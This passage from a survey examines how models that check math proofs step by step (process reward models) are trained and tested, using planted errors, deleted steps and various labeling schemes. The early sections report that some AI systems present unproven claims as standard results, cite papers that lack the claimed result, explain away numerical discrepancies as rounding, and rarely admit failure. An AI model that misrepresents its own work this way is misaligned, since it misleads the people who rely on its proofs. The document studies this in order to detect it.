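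Two judges independently graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², which equals 0.904 when p is about 5%. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, not because the two read the rules differently. Judges can agree more easily on a verdict for a whole proof than on the position of an error, but the rules probably helped too, because they specify which omissions to forgive.

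A proof could pass even if it skipped a step that follows with little work or missed an edge case that is easy to settle. It failed if it called a step trivial when the reason was not immediately obvious, left out heavy algebra, or generalized from a pattern without proving it. Because the solvers had instructions not to skip steps, the judges were told to assume that a model did not know how to derive a step it called trivial.

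That assumption settles by rule something that the text of a proof often cannot show, namely whether the writer had a reason at all. Some of the proofs suggest that it was fair:

- Among more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, only 114 admitted that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 wrote all but five of those.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same geometry problem from the 2004 IMO shortlist in over 15 solutions, often to problems that had nothing to do with geometry. It did so at points where it appeared to be stuck.
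- Grok 3 Mini had to prove that three points lie on a triangle's inscribed circle for every acute triangle. It discussed the equilateral case, cited numerical examples, put the discrepancies down to rounding and appealed to symmetry.

Deleting a step from a correct proof would not reproduce the last two, because a deletion always leaves a gap that a true argument once filled. The corpus also contains simple errors, such as DeepSeek-R1 reversing an inequality sign partway through a proof. Each label comes with a written justification but no category, so the corpus has no counts of gaps and slips, though someone could produce them by sorting the justifications.

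*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a benchmark, IneqMath, that uses five model-based judges. One checks the final answer, and the other four each check the steps for one kind of fault. The "toy case" judge flags solutions that argue from a few examples. This matters for inequalities because they have to hold over a continuous range. For example, a + b ≥ 2ab is true for all positive a and b up to 1 but false at a = b = 2. The "logical gap" judge flags missing transitions, unjustified claims and vague derivations. Another judge flags rounded numbers used in place of exact ones, and the last flags miscalculations. Because the judges are separate, a solution can fail for both a gap and a miscalculation, whereas a first-error label records only whichever came first. All five judges agreed closely with human labels.

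### Unsupported premises in research mathematics

Competition problems have known solutions and familiar methods. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) offers a test closer to research, with ten questions from the mathematicians' own work. They had already answered each question with a proof of about five pages or less, but had not released the answers. Models such as GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think struggled with many of the questions in one-shot tests. The mathematicians later published their solutions with comments.

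In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) sorted the failures described in those comments into four modes. One is inventing a citation, and the other three correspond closely to unjustified leaps, misread problems and omissions.

*Premise smuggling* means asserting a non-trivial claim without proof or citation, usually as if it were background knowledge. One question asks whether a probability distribution from quantum field theory, defined over random fields in three dimensions, assigns probability zero to exactly the same events as a shifted copy of itself. It does not. The model answered that it does, because it assumed that the distribution is equivalent, in this sense, to a simpler Gaussian one. Its solution presented this as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". The rest of the solution follows correctly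 from that claim, but the claim is false in three dimensions and is exactly what the question was designed to test.

*Silent reformulation* means solving a related, easier problem and presenting the result as an answer to the original. For example, one question asks for a Markov chain, a random process that jumps between states, with a particular long-run distribution. The chain's jump probabilities must not use the polynomials that define that distribution. The model dropped this condition and gave a standard construction, Metropolis–Hastings, which uses the target distribution to set the jump probabilities. In some runs, the model also misread the problem by replacing the polynomials with a better-known family.

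The third mode is a *local-to-global gap*, in which each local step is correct but the model never checks that they fit together. One question asks whether a surface built from flat pieces in four-dimensional space can always be smoothed in a certain way. The model showed how to smooth it near each corner but did not check that the separate smoothings were compatible where they overlapped. The false minimum of (x + 1/x) + (x + 4/x) is a small example of the same flaw, since the two brackets reach their minimums at different values of x.

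A one-step edit could represent some of these modes better than others. A smuggled premise appears in a specific sentence, so a developer could plant one by rewriting a step as a confident false claim and regenerating what follows. The compatibility gap has no false sentence before the conclusion, so to plant it a developer would have to remove the whole argument that joins the local pieces from a complete proof.

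Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then looked for smuggled premises in new proofs. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on three of the ten questions, three times each, and lost one run to a usage limit. None of the eight proofs was right, and a manual audit found that every proof depended on at least one unsupported premise. Invented citations were not the problem, since an automatic search matched 16 of the 22 references to real papers, though it was inconclusive on the other six.

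Their detector first searches a proof for phrases such as "well-known", "standard argument" and "clearly". A second model then reads each match with 300 characters of context and decides whether the sentence makes a non-trivial claim that the proof relies on but does not support. The detector flagged five sentences, all correctly, but they came from only four of the eight proofs. In the other four, the premise was implicit. One of these proofs used none of the phrases the search looks for. It applied a real theorem about an integral as though an extra factor in the integrand made no difference, when that factor was the point of the question.

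Eight proofs are too few to estimate rates well. If they were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval would run from 63% to 100% for the share of proofs with a smuggled premise, and from 16% to 84% for the share the detector catches. But they are repeated attempts at three questions, which Banerjee and Bhattacharjee chose because the mathematicians' comments had already pointed to invented citations or smuggled premises there. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also weaker than the models in the original test. The audit does show that such premises occur without suspicious wording, and that checking citations will not find them.

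Expert referees described similar gaps in a larger sample a few months later. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) had four AI systems attempt ten new problems and recruited 30 specialists to grade the 39 solutions, with at least two specialists per solution. Seven problems received at least one passing solution. The referees repeatedly reported that the systems wrote out routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest steps. The systems sometimes appealed to "standard arguments" or cited papers that did not contain the claimed result.

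This observation isn't based on a count, but it matters for imitating natural gaps. If models tend to leave gaps at the hardest step of a proof, a developer who deletes steps at random will mostly create gaps elsewhere.

### Counts from late 2026

The rate of failure has fallen quickly since these studies. In the third First Proof test, in October 2026, five systems attempted ten unpublished research problems. According to First Proof (2026), ProofCouncil, an academic system that coordinates several models, solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model had each solved two fewer in the previous round. Between them, the five systems solved all ten problems, but Humanize, which uses the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none and made major errors in every submission.

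Systems have also become more willing to leave a problem unanswered, at least when the scoring encourages it. The third round deducted points for wrong solutions. Siege, an Anthropic entry built on Claude Opus 5.5, declined five problems and got three of the other five right, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

The kinds of failure that remain are less clear. In First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, but none of these scores distinguishes a missing case from a false lemma. The referee reports are public and may well contain the information needed to sort the failures.

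Mistakes also turn up in proofs that a developer has already reviewed. Leech and colleagues noted that OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others within days of its October release on 372 problems. They describe this as normal for mathematics at this level. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI system for refereeing papers, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision.

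The same notes describe a proof that GPT-6 Pro drafted and OpenAI's Codex reviewed. OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired it, and three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found no errors, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. So the strongest models of late 2026 still write flawed proofs that other strong models accept. None of these reports breaks down the failures by type.

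### How categories and graders change the counts

Results from the studies that do name types of failure can't simply be added together, because their definitions would put the same solution in different categories. The table below applies three published sets of definitions to the four faulty solutions of the x ≥ 5 problem.

| Faulty solution | Zheng and colleagues | Guo, Liu and colleagues | Guo, Yang and colleagues |
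|---|---|---|---|
| Discards 2 without giving a reason | Completeness error, or no error | Vague argument, or no error | Logical fallacy, or no error |
| Tries whole numbers only | Logical error | Hidden assumption or overgeneralization | Solution by guess |
| Gives both 2 and 9 | Completeness error | Transformation error | Logical fallacy |
| Reads x ≥ 5 as x ≤ 5 | Conceptual error | Transformation error | Logical fallacy |

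One study's high count of "logical fallacies" is therefore compatible with another's low count of "transformation errors". Neither count shows how often models misread problems, because both categories also include solutions that drop a condition.

How strictly proofs are judged matters at least as much as how failures are categorized. Guo, Liu and colleagues had two other models judge the same proofs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had judged. Gemini passed 32.5% of o3's proofs, DeepSeek-R1-0528 passed 46.5% and Doubao-1.6 passed 63.5%. The ranking of the solvers stayed largely the same, but the number of o3's failures nearly halved between the strictest judge and the most lenient. The share of failures due to gaps would fall if the lenient judges mainly forgave gaps, and rise if they mainly overlooked false steps. The comparison covers only accuracy, so it doesn't show which happened.

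Human graders also work to different thresholds. The Open Proof Corpus passes a proof that would earn at least five points out of seven, which forgives small omissions. The referees for First Proof's second batch passed a proof with an error or gap, subject to minor revisions, if they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without anyone reviewing the correction. Otherwise the proof needed major revisions and failed. The ProcessBench rule counts a gap that affects validity as an error however easy it is to repair, so a proof that passes First Proof's test could still get a step number instead of −1.

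## Training sets that delete steps or plant errors by type

Calculation errors made up a small share of the failures in the olympiad solutions that Guo, Yang and colleagues studied, so a verifier trained only on them would see few of the kinds of failure that were common there. Since 2024, several developers have tried to widen the range of errors in training sets, either by specifying the type of error they want or by deleting part of a correct solution. The main difficulty is telling whether an edit made the solution faulty.

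### Choosing the error before writing the step

In *FG-PRM*, Li, Luo and Du (2024) planted six types of error, one type at a time, in correct solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. A language model first checked whether a step could contain that type of error. For example, a step can contain a calculation error only if it includes arithmetic, and it can misquote the problem only if it mentions something from the problem. If the step qualified, Llama-3-70B was given the problem, the correct steps so far, and instructions with two worked examples of that error type, and it wrote a faulty next step. This produced 12,000 examples from about 800 solutions in each collection.

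The label is the type the generator was told to produce. The team trained a separate PRM for each type because a single model classifying all six tended to output "no error".

The scores below are F1 on planted errors in MATH solutions. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged steps that have the error) with recall (the share of steps with the error that the model flags), and its maximum is 1.

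| Type | Example of a faulty step | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Context inconsistency | The problem gives away 2 apples, the step gives away 3 | 0.488 |
| Logical inconsistency | A week has 7 days, then the step multiplies by 6 | 0.549 |
| Instruction inconsistency | The problem asks for a fraction, the step answers 0.25 | 0.529 |
| Calculation error | 2 × (4 + 3) = 16 | 0.398 |
| Factual inconsistency | Sydney is the capital of Australia | 0.422 |
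| Fabrication | Atlantis has about 1.2 million inhabitants | 0.608 |

The average is 0.499. (The low score for calculation errors is doubtful, because the precision and recall published for that type would give about 0.47.)

In a test on natural errors, ChatGPT solved MATH problems, and annotators collected 50 solutions for each error type, each with at least one error of that type. The average F1 was 0.484, nearly the same as on planted errors. F1 for misquotations of the problem was 0.526, slightly higher than on planted errors. These results are encouraging, but the annotators sorted the errors by the same six types, so the test excludes errors that fit none of them.

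All six definitions describe something a step contains, so none covers a missing step. In the x ≥ 5 problem (find all x ≥ 5 with x + 7 = (x − 5)²), step 4 discards the root 2 because of the condition. The generator could replace that step with "the condition x ≤ 5 rules out 9", which misreads the problem. It could also follow the two roots with "so the answers are 2 and 9", which drops the condition. Dropping the condition takes one move because the generator writes a next step and doesn't have to fit a change into a finished solution. But the skipped justification makes no false statement and contradicts nothing, so it fits none of the six types. The search through whole numbers doesn't fit any of them either, unless someone stretches "context inconsistency" to cover an assumption the problem never made.

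Planted fabrications resemble the smuggled premises that Banerjee and Bhattacharjee found in research-level proofs, but they are much cruder. Smuggled premises are about real mathematics, while one example in the generator's instructions credits a "Dr. Eleanor Rigby" with work on temporal physics. The prompt also tells the generator to avoid contradicting well-known facts. Even the older models in the comparison caught nearly all of these fabrications (92% for ChatGPT and 99% for Claude 3 Haiku).

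Li and colleagues also used FG-PRM to pick the best of 64 solutions by Llama-3-70B. With Llama-3-8B as the base model, FG-PRM reached 58% on MATH, against 53% for a PRM trained on human step labels. Removing the instruction-inconsistency PRM lowered accuracy by two points, and removing the calculation PRM lowered it by five. The test set had 100 problems, so two points is about two problems. The measure counts only final answers, so catching a gap in a solution that ends correctly would not raise the score.

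### Asking for realistic mistakes

*ProJudge* (Ai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the generator more freedom. GPT-4o receives a science or mathematics problem, a correct solution and definitions of six error types. It then writes three to five faulty versions of the solution, each with several errors meant to resemble common mistakes by students or AI. Two of the definitions cover more than false statements. A "reasoning error" can include a gap in the logical flow, and a "question understanding error" can include a misread question or a misapplied condition.

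GPT-4o also marks each step right or wrong, names the error type and describes the error, as the contractors for OpenAI's code critic did when they described the bugs they inserted. The label therefore depends on GPT-4o's description of its own error. Filters then remove examples with missing or contradictory annotations or repetitive errors, but they can still keep a solution labeled faulty whose "gap" is harmless.

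The prompt instructs GPT-4o not to repeat the same reason for an error across steps. This makes realistic misreadings less likely, because a solver who misreads a condition tends to use the wrong version throughout. The prompt also requires solutions that "remain logically consistent", which GPT-4o has to reconcile with the first instruction.

Ai and colleagues concede that planted errors may differ from natural ones, and they criticize test sets such as PRMBench for using errors that a model was instructed to write. In their own training set, 26,249 of the 173,354 examples have planted errors. The rest are solutions by nine models, with labels from GPT-4o.

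They tested three judges trained on this mixture against human labels for 50,118 steps, mostly from solutions by other models. The judges decided correctly whether a step was right or wrong 81% to 85% of the time. Naming the type was harder:

| Judge | Reasoning errors named correctly | Question-understanding errors named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B, trained | 54.0% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained | 46.4% | 1.6% |
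| Qwen2-VL-7B, trained | 52.3% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 52.9% | 30.1% |

The published percentages for question-understanding errors are all multiples of 1/186, so the test probably contains 186 such steps. The best of the trained judges labeled only 8 of them as question-understanding errors, even though the judges were given the correct final answer. A judge may have marked a step as wrong but chosen another error type, so the figures don't show how many misreadings went unnoticed. The poor result also can't be attributed to planted errors in particular, since they made up only 15% of the training set. But listing misread questions among the error types in the prompt evidently did not produce judges that recognize them, and the judges also performed far worse than the model that had labeled their data.

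### Deleting steps

*Mind the Gap* builds its training set, ScaleQM+, by deleting steps from complete solutions in an existing collection, ScaleQuestMath. The procedure splits each solution into steps at blank lines and keeps solutions with at least six steps. It removes one or two steps from solutions of up to ten steps and one to three from longer ones. It may remove the first step but never the last. It leaves one solution in five intact so that the model also trains on examples with nothing to repair. This gives 588,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples.

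The model trained on them, CoT-Bridge, reads a solution and returns the positions of the gaps with text to fill them. On the test solutions, 78.0% of the positions it returned were places where a step had been deleted, and it found 78.4% of all the deletions. Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model without this training, scored about 34% on both measures.

Finding a deleted step is a different task from finding a fault. The x ≥ 5 solution shows the difference, although its five steps are too few for the real procedure. Deleting step 2, which collects the terms, leaves a jump from the expanded square to the two roots that any reader can fill in. Deleting step 4 removes the only reason for discarding the root 2. ScaleQM+ would label both positions as gaps, and the procedure has no test for which is more serious. It doesn't need one, because CoT-Bridge is meant to make worked solutions easier for other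 models to learn from.

CoT-Bridge made about 709,000 insertions in the 395,000 solutions of MetaMathQA and 1.6 million in the 859,000 solutions of NuminaMath, nearly two per solution in both cases. Most of these insertions more plausibly add detail than repair faults, because if every one repaired a fault, two collections that developers routinely train on would average almost two faults per solution. Only about 2% of the insertions concerned checking or summing up the result, the part of a solution where a forgotten condition on x would often be noticed.

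Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 3.4 points in average accuracy when it trained on the expanded NuminaMath solutions instead of the originals. Insertions at random positions gained only 0.6 points, so CoT-Bridge's positions were better than chance. On MetaMathQA, though, random insertions gained 1.8 points, about half of the 3.4 gained with CoT-Bridge's positions. None of these comparisons tests whether a solution was invalid before the repair.

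Deletion also cannot produce the other three failures, since the answer never changes and every remaining line comes from the original solution.

### Skipped facts in symbolic logic

Chi and Wang come closer to a gap whose label is certain. Their chains consist of symbolic facts and rules, and each step lists the facts it uses, the rule it applies and its conclusion. One of their 11 error types is the "missing prerequisite", in which a step applies a rule before the chain has established one of the facts the rule needs.

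In their example, the correct chain derives that a baker called Monkey Buns makes pastries shaped like animals, then uses this fact to derive that baking brings him joy. The faulty chain leaves out the pastries and goes straight to the joy. Its conclusion is still true and follows from the earlier statements, since a prover could supply the missing step. The prover test used for most of the other error types would therefore discard this example. For a missing prerequisite, the program instead checks the order of dependencies to confirm that the step needs a fact that does not appear earlier in the chain.

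This is a skipped justification whose label a program can confirm, because the format requires each step to apply one rule to facts already stated. Ordinary mathematical writing has no such requirement, and a reader of an informal solution might well accept the jump.

Chi and Wang label the first faulty step and every later step negative, because the later steps rest on an unsupported one. In the baker example, all the later steps are true and the chain reaches the same conclusion as the correct version, so a PRM that learns from it is trained to score several true and properly derived statements as wrong.

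In another type, "drop condition", a step uses only part of a compound premise. For example, if F2 requires both F6 and F7, and F6 is false, the faulty step uses only F7 to conclude that F2 is true. This type is less relevant than it sounds because the error is a false deduction at a definite line, unlike the dropped condition in the x ≥ 5 problem.

Of the 20,000 training examples, 4.3% have missing prerequisites and 9.7% have dropped conditions. More than half confuse logical connectives, such as treating "exactly one of these" as "at least one of these". Another 5.9% repeat a fact already derived, which also counts as an error, although most human graders would not mark it wrong.

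On seven logic benchmarks, the trained PRMs chose among eight candidate answers. For answers by Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy was 59.1% with the trained PRM, compared with 52.8% with the untrained model as selector and 57.4% with a plain majority vote. For answers by Qwen-2.5-7B, it was 61.5% with the trained PRM, compared with 56.7% with the untrained model and 61.0% with a version trained on mathematics.

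The transfer to mathematics was weaker. ProcessBench uses an F1 score out of 100 that combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones. The Llama model's score rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and to 19.2 with 20,000. The model improved without training on any mathematics, but a verifier that scores 19 is of little practical use. ProcessBench doesn't record types of error, so the result can't show whether training on missing prerequisites helped the PRM detect gaps in mathematical solutions.

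### Editing the statement

Editing the problem can produce failures that editing a single step cannot. *FORMALRX* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made such edits on a large scale, but its purpose was to check autoformalization, the translation of a mathematical statement from ordinary language into a formal language such as Lean. A translation can be valid Lean and still express a different problem.

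They began with 17,825 statements that had good translations. Claude Sonnet 4 read each translation, decided which of 28 error types could apply, and wrote a faulty version for each applicable type. In one, it changed a theorem about the product of two functions into one about their sum. Several types closely match failures in the x ≥ 5 problem. A translation can lose a constraint on a variable, get the constraint wrong, or add one that the original lacks.

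Suppose a problem requires x ≥ 5, but its Lean statement omits that condition, changes it to x ≤ 5, or adds that x is an integer. Correct solutions to these three versions, paired with the original wording, can serve as examples of a dropped condition, a misread problem and an unverified assumption, respectively.

Wang and colleagues did not attach solutions, so their data can't train a step verifier until a developer solves each altered statement and labels the solutions. With theorems, a careless change can also make the statement false, so that no proof exists.

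Their labels went through more checks than those in FG-PRM or ProJudge. Lean compiled every faulty version, which ruled out syntax errors but could not show that the meaning had changed. Claude Sonnet 4 then classified each difference again, and 52,521 of the 56,673 compiled versions received a stable label. Lean experts approved 78% of a sample of the original edits and 86% of a sample of the second classifications. A separate check of 200 finished examples found that 98% had the right label.

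The trained model, FormalRx-8B, scored an F1 of 0.881 at telling faulty translations from faithful ones on the planted test set. On two sets of natural translation errors, ConsistencyCheck and EPLA, it scored 0.596 and 0.502. Much of that drop reflects the smaller share of faulty examples in the natural sets. A model that always answered "faulty" would score roughly 0.86 on the planted set, where about three quarters of the examples are faulty, and roughly 0.5 on each natural set, where about a third are.

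Recall gives a fairer comparison because it does not depend on the mix.

| Share of faulty translations found | Planted | ConsistencyCheck | EPLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 87% | 64% | 53% |
| FormalRx-8B (Qwen3-8B after training) | 84% | 65% | 49% |

Natural mismatches were harder to find than planted ones, and training on planted mismatches did not help the model find more of either. What improved was precision, from 80% to 93% on the planted set and from 51% to 55% on ConsistencyCheck. (EPLA is the weaker evidence, since the researchers report problems with the quality of its labels.)

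The choice of edits mattered a lot. For comparison, the team trained a model on mechanical changes, such as altering a constant or an exponent or negating an equality. That model was almost always right when it called a planted translation faulty, but it found only 5% of the faulty ones. The test set came from the broader recipe, which favors the model trained on that recipe. Still, a verifier trained on a narrow set of edits can evidently miss most other errors.

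### Which failures have a generator

| Training set | What the developer edits | Failures it can reach | What secures the label | Result on natural data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FG-PRM | Writes a faulty next step of a chosen type | Misread problem, dropped condition | The instruction to the generator | Average F1 of 0.484 on errors of the same six types |
| ScaleQM+ | Deletes one to three steps | Skipped justification | A record of what was deleted | Better training solutions, no measure of faults |
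| ProJudge | Rewrites a solution with several errors | Misread problem and gaps, if GPT-4o picks them | GPT-4o's own description | 1.6% to 4.3% of misreadings named correctly |
| Chi and Wang | Corrupts a symbolic step and recomputes the rest | Skipped justification | A prover, or a check of dependencies | F1 of 19.2 on ProcessBench, not split by type |
| FormalRx | Changes a formal statement | Misread problem, dropped condition and added assumption, but without solutions | Lean, a second classification and expert samples | 65% and 49% of faulty translations found |

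There is a workable way to generate skipped justifications in symbolic logic, where a program can confirm each gap. In ordinary mathematics, deleting steps can produce any number of gaps, but nobody knows which ones a grader would count as errors.

A good generator of misread problems and dropped conditions would combine two existing methods. FG-PRM can plant either error in a single step but does not check the result. Wang and colleagues can alter a problem statement and check the alteration fairly well. Solving the altered statement and pairing that solution with the original problem would produce the consistent errors that models make, but none of these five projects does this.

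The training sets cover unverified assumptions less well. FG-PRM has no error type for them, and ProJudge mentions only invalid inferences and gaps in general. Adding a premise to the problem statement would work for the whole-number search. It would be harder with a proof that applies a theorem without checking its conditions, because that assumption belongs to one inference and may have no natural place in the problem.

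None of the training sets in this section generates larger omissions. Planting a failure like the unchecked smoothing of a surface in First Proof would require removing a whole line of argument and rewriting the rest so that it still reads as complete. ScaleQM+ removes at most three steps and does not rewrite the remaining ones.

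## Training on planted errors compared with training on natural ones

No training set covers every way a solution can go wrong, but it may not need to. A verifier trained on planted errors might learn to check solutions carefully in general, and so notice a missing case even if none of the planted errors was of that kind. Or it might learn to recognize only the kinds of errors that developers plant. Experiments with code, mathematics and simple puzzles give some support to both possibilities, but few of them vary only whether the errors are planted or natural.

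### Inserted bugs in code

McAleese and colleagues ran an early test in 2024 with CriticGPT, their critic for code. Contractors inserted bugs into ChatGPT's programs and described them. They also had to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but the rule made the bugs noticeably harder to find. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered program, including one made from their own descriptions. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

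The team tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs it had not seen in training and on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made itself and a contractor had pointed out during routine rating work. On the natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time, and preferred them to ChatGPT's critiques at the same rate. CriticGPT also had higher precision and recall on these bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

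So a critic that practiced mostly on inserted bugs did improve on natural ones. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse on both test sets. (GPT-4 did the scoring in that comparison, in place of the contractors.)

McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critics trained on natural bugs did worse because the rankings they learned from were less consistent. Contractors often disagreed about which critique was better when they had no particular bug in mind, and they agreed more when they had a description of an inserted bug. The benefit of training on inserted bugs may therefore have come from the descriptions. A critic trained on natural bugs with equally clear descriptions might have done just as well, but the comparison doesn't include one, so it doesn't show that inserted bugs teach more than natural ones.

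Training on inserted bugs also taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among those bugs, at least before the team added a search procedure that favors longer critiques. The rankings may explain this. If contractors seldom insert a bug by removing a check, a comment about a missing check will seldom match the bug they have in mind and may look like a nitpick. A critic could then learn to stop making comments it could make before training.

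McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that inserted bugs are "quite different" from the errors that language models make naturally, and they suggest training models to insert more realistic bugs. They also did not study bugs spread over many lines, the closest equivalent in code to an argument whose parts don't fit together.

### Natural bugs that a person has already caught

The natural bugs in the CriticGPT test are a biased sample, because a contractor had to notice each one for it to be included. Suppose ChatGPT makes 100 bugs, of which 60 are obvious and 40 are subtle, and contractors notice 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. The test set then has 48 obvious bugs and 8 subtle ones, so subtle bugs make up one seventh of the test set but two fifths of all the bugs. A critic that finds 90% of the obvious bugs and 30% of the subtle ones would find 81% of the bugs in the test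 set but only 66% of all the bugs.

These numbers are invented, but the team's measurements fit the pattern. People wrote comprehensive critiques more often for the natural bugs than for the inserted ones, and the natural bugs were less severe on average. If reviewers overlook missing code more often than wrong code, which seems likely, the test set also contains too few omissions.

The inserted bugs are also a biased sample, since contractors chose them partly because a critic sometimes missed them. A critic's scores on inserted and natural bugs therefore differ because of difficulty as well as origin.

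Two smaller experiments did not rely on bugs that people had already noticed. In the first, McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which contained no code. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic can evidently find natural errors that a person has missed, even outside code. But the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers that the critic had flagged, and neither measures how many errors the critic missed.

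The second experiment used competitive programming problems, where a test suite decides whether a program is correct. Contractors saw one passing and one failing solution by ChatGPT and had 20 minutes to pick the passing one without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help them significantly. The team had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, and suspects that the critic needed far more computation to find their bugs. Still, the result suggests that a critic that does well on natural bugs people notice can fail on those they overlook.

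### How ProcessBench ranks verifiers

ProcessBench has less of this bias because its annotators searched every solution for errors. Its F1 score is a harmonic mean, so a verifier that accepts everything scores 0.

Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on PRM800K, which has human labels for natural solutions. The resulting PRM scored 56.5, while the five open PRMs they compared it with scored between 26.6 and 42.1.

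This ranking is at most indirect evidence about how planted errors compare with natural ones, because at least three of the five open PRMs also learned from natural solutions. Those three differ in their step labels, which came from sampled continuations instead of from people. Zheng and colleagues do not describe the labels behind the other two, which are from the company Skywork.

To label a step by sampling, a developer cuts the solution off after that step and has a model finish it several times. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, describe two ways to turn the results into a label. If a_k is the final answer of continuation k, out of K continuations, and a* is the correct answer, then

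soft label = (number of continuations with a_k = a*) / K,

hard label = 1 if a_k = a* for at least one k, and 0 otherwise.

The hard label counts a step as correct if any continuation from it succeeds. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses this rule and speeds up the search for the first error by repeatedly halving the solution. If some continuation from the middle succeeds, the first error must be in the second half, and otherwise in the first. With 16 steps and 8 continuations at each cut, this takes about 32 continuations instead of the 128 needed to check every step.

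The method takes few resources, but it labels many faulty steps as correct. Like the filter that Chen and colleagues apply to planted errors, it misses skipped justifications and unverified assumptions that don't change the final answer.

A misreading may also be labeled correct, as with the solution that reads x ≥ 5 as x ≤ 5, because only one of the eight continuations has to recover. If each continuation has a 10% chance of rereading the problem and recovering, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%.

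Xie and colleagues call these labels false positives. Sampling also produces false negatives, which are correct steps labeled "incorrect" because the model can't finish a hard problem from there. Xie and colleagues compared hard labels with human labels on steps from PRM800K and found that the two agreed on only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on which model wrote the continuations.

### Changing only the labels

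In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on several sets of labels to find out how much the labels matter. None of the training sets contained planted errors.

| Source of the step labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Error located when the final answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
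| Sampled continuations, from the public Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 3.6% |
| Sampled continuations, from the team's own data | 860,000 | 40.1 | – |
| A language model as judge, on the same 860,000 solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | – |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 33.4% |
| Continuations and judge, kept only where they agree | 1.5 million | 73.5 | 55.7% |

(The last column pools the published results for the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer and a flawed step.)

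The second and third rows are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in their labels. Replacing sampled labels with a judge's verdicts raised the score by 6.4 points. The gain came from the harder problems. The score rose from 19.8 to 36.1 on Omni-MATH, which includes problems up to olympiad level, but fell from 74.0 to 60.9 on GSM8K, which has grade-school problems.

The last column is the most relevant to omissions, although it also includes ordinary slips that didn't change the answer. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd labels almost never located the error in these solutions. Those labels count a step as correct if a sampled continuation from it reaches the right answer. This is usually possible when the solution itself reaches that answer, so the labels rarely marked such errors.

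The PRM in the bottom row used no human step labels but outperformed the one trained on them. It was trained on natural solutions for which the sampling method and the judge located the first error at the same step. It also had more training data, so this filter may not explain the whole difference.

Xie and colleagues improved the labels but kept the same 128,000 solutions. Their PRM scored 30.4 with raw hard labels. They then used a language model to find continuations that reached the right answer only by correcting the step in question, and counted those as failures. This raised the score to 44.3. In a final stage, they repeatedly used the PRM to revise labels that conflicted strongly with its predictions and trained it on the result, which raised the score to 57.4.

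That is a gain of 27 points with no change in the solutions or their errors, nearly as large as the widest gap in the original ProcessBench ranking (about 30 points). Label quality alone could therefore explain most of that ranking. Planted errors might even do well by comparison, since their labels are mostly reliable except when the error is a skipped justification.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also finds that label quality matters. A PRM trained on automatically generated "pseudo-labels" scored very low, and the paper concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for ProcessBench.

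Testing PRMs by having them choose the best of several solutions can hide these differences. When Zhang, Zheng and colleagues had their PRMs pick one of eight candidates, the order reversed. The PRM trained on sampled labels from the team's data chose a right answer 65.9% of the time on average, compared with 65.3% for the judge's labels and 64.9% for human labels. A majority vote got 66.2%. This test counts only final answers, so it gives little evidence about gaps. The same is true of the similar tests of FG-PRM and the symbolic-logic PRMs.

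### Combining planted and natural errors

Two projects trained a verifier on one kind of error and then the other. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) began with planted errors. A large teacher model, Qwen3-235B, put an error into one step of a correct solution, carried its effect through the later steps and wrote an analysis of the result. The four types of error were miscalculations, invalid inferences, contradictions of earlier conclusions and departures from the problem's objective. A much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, learned to produce the same kind of analysis.

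After this first stage, the small model scored 72.3 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the PRM that Zheng and colleagues had trained on PRM800K. The second stage used reinforcement learning on hard examples from PRM800K and raised the score to 74.3. A 14-billion-parameter version reached 75.8.

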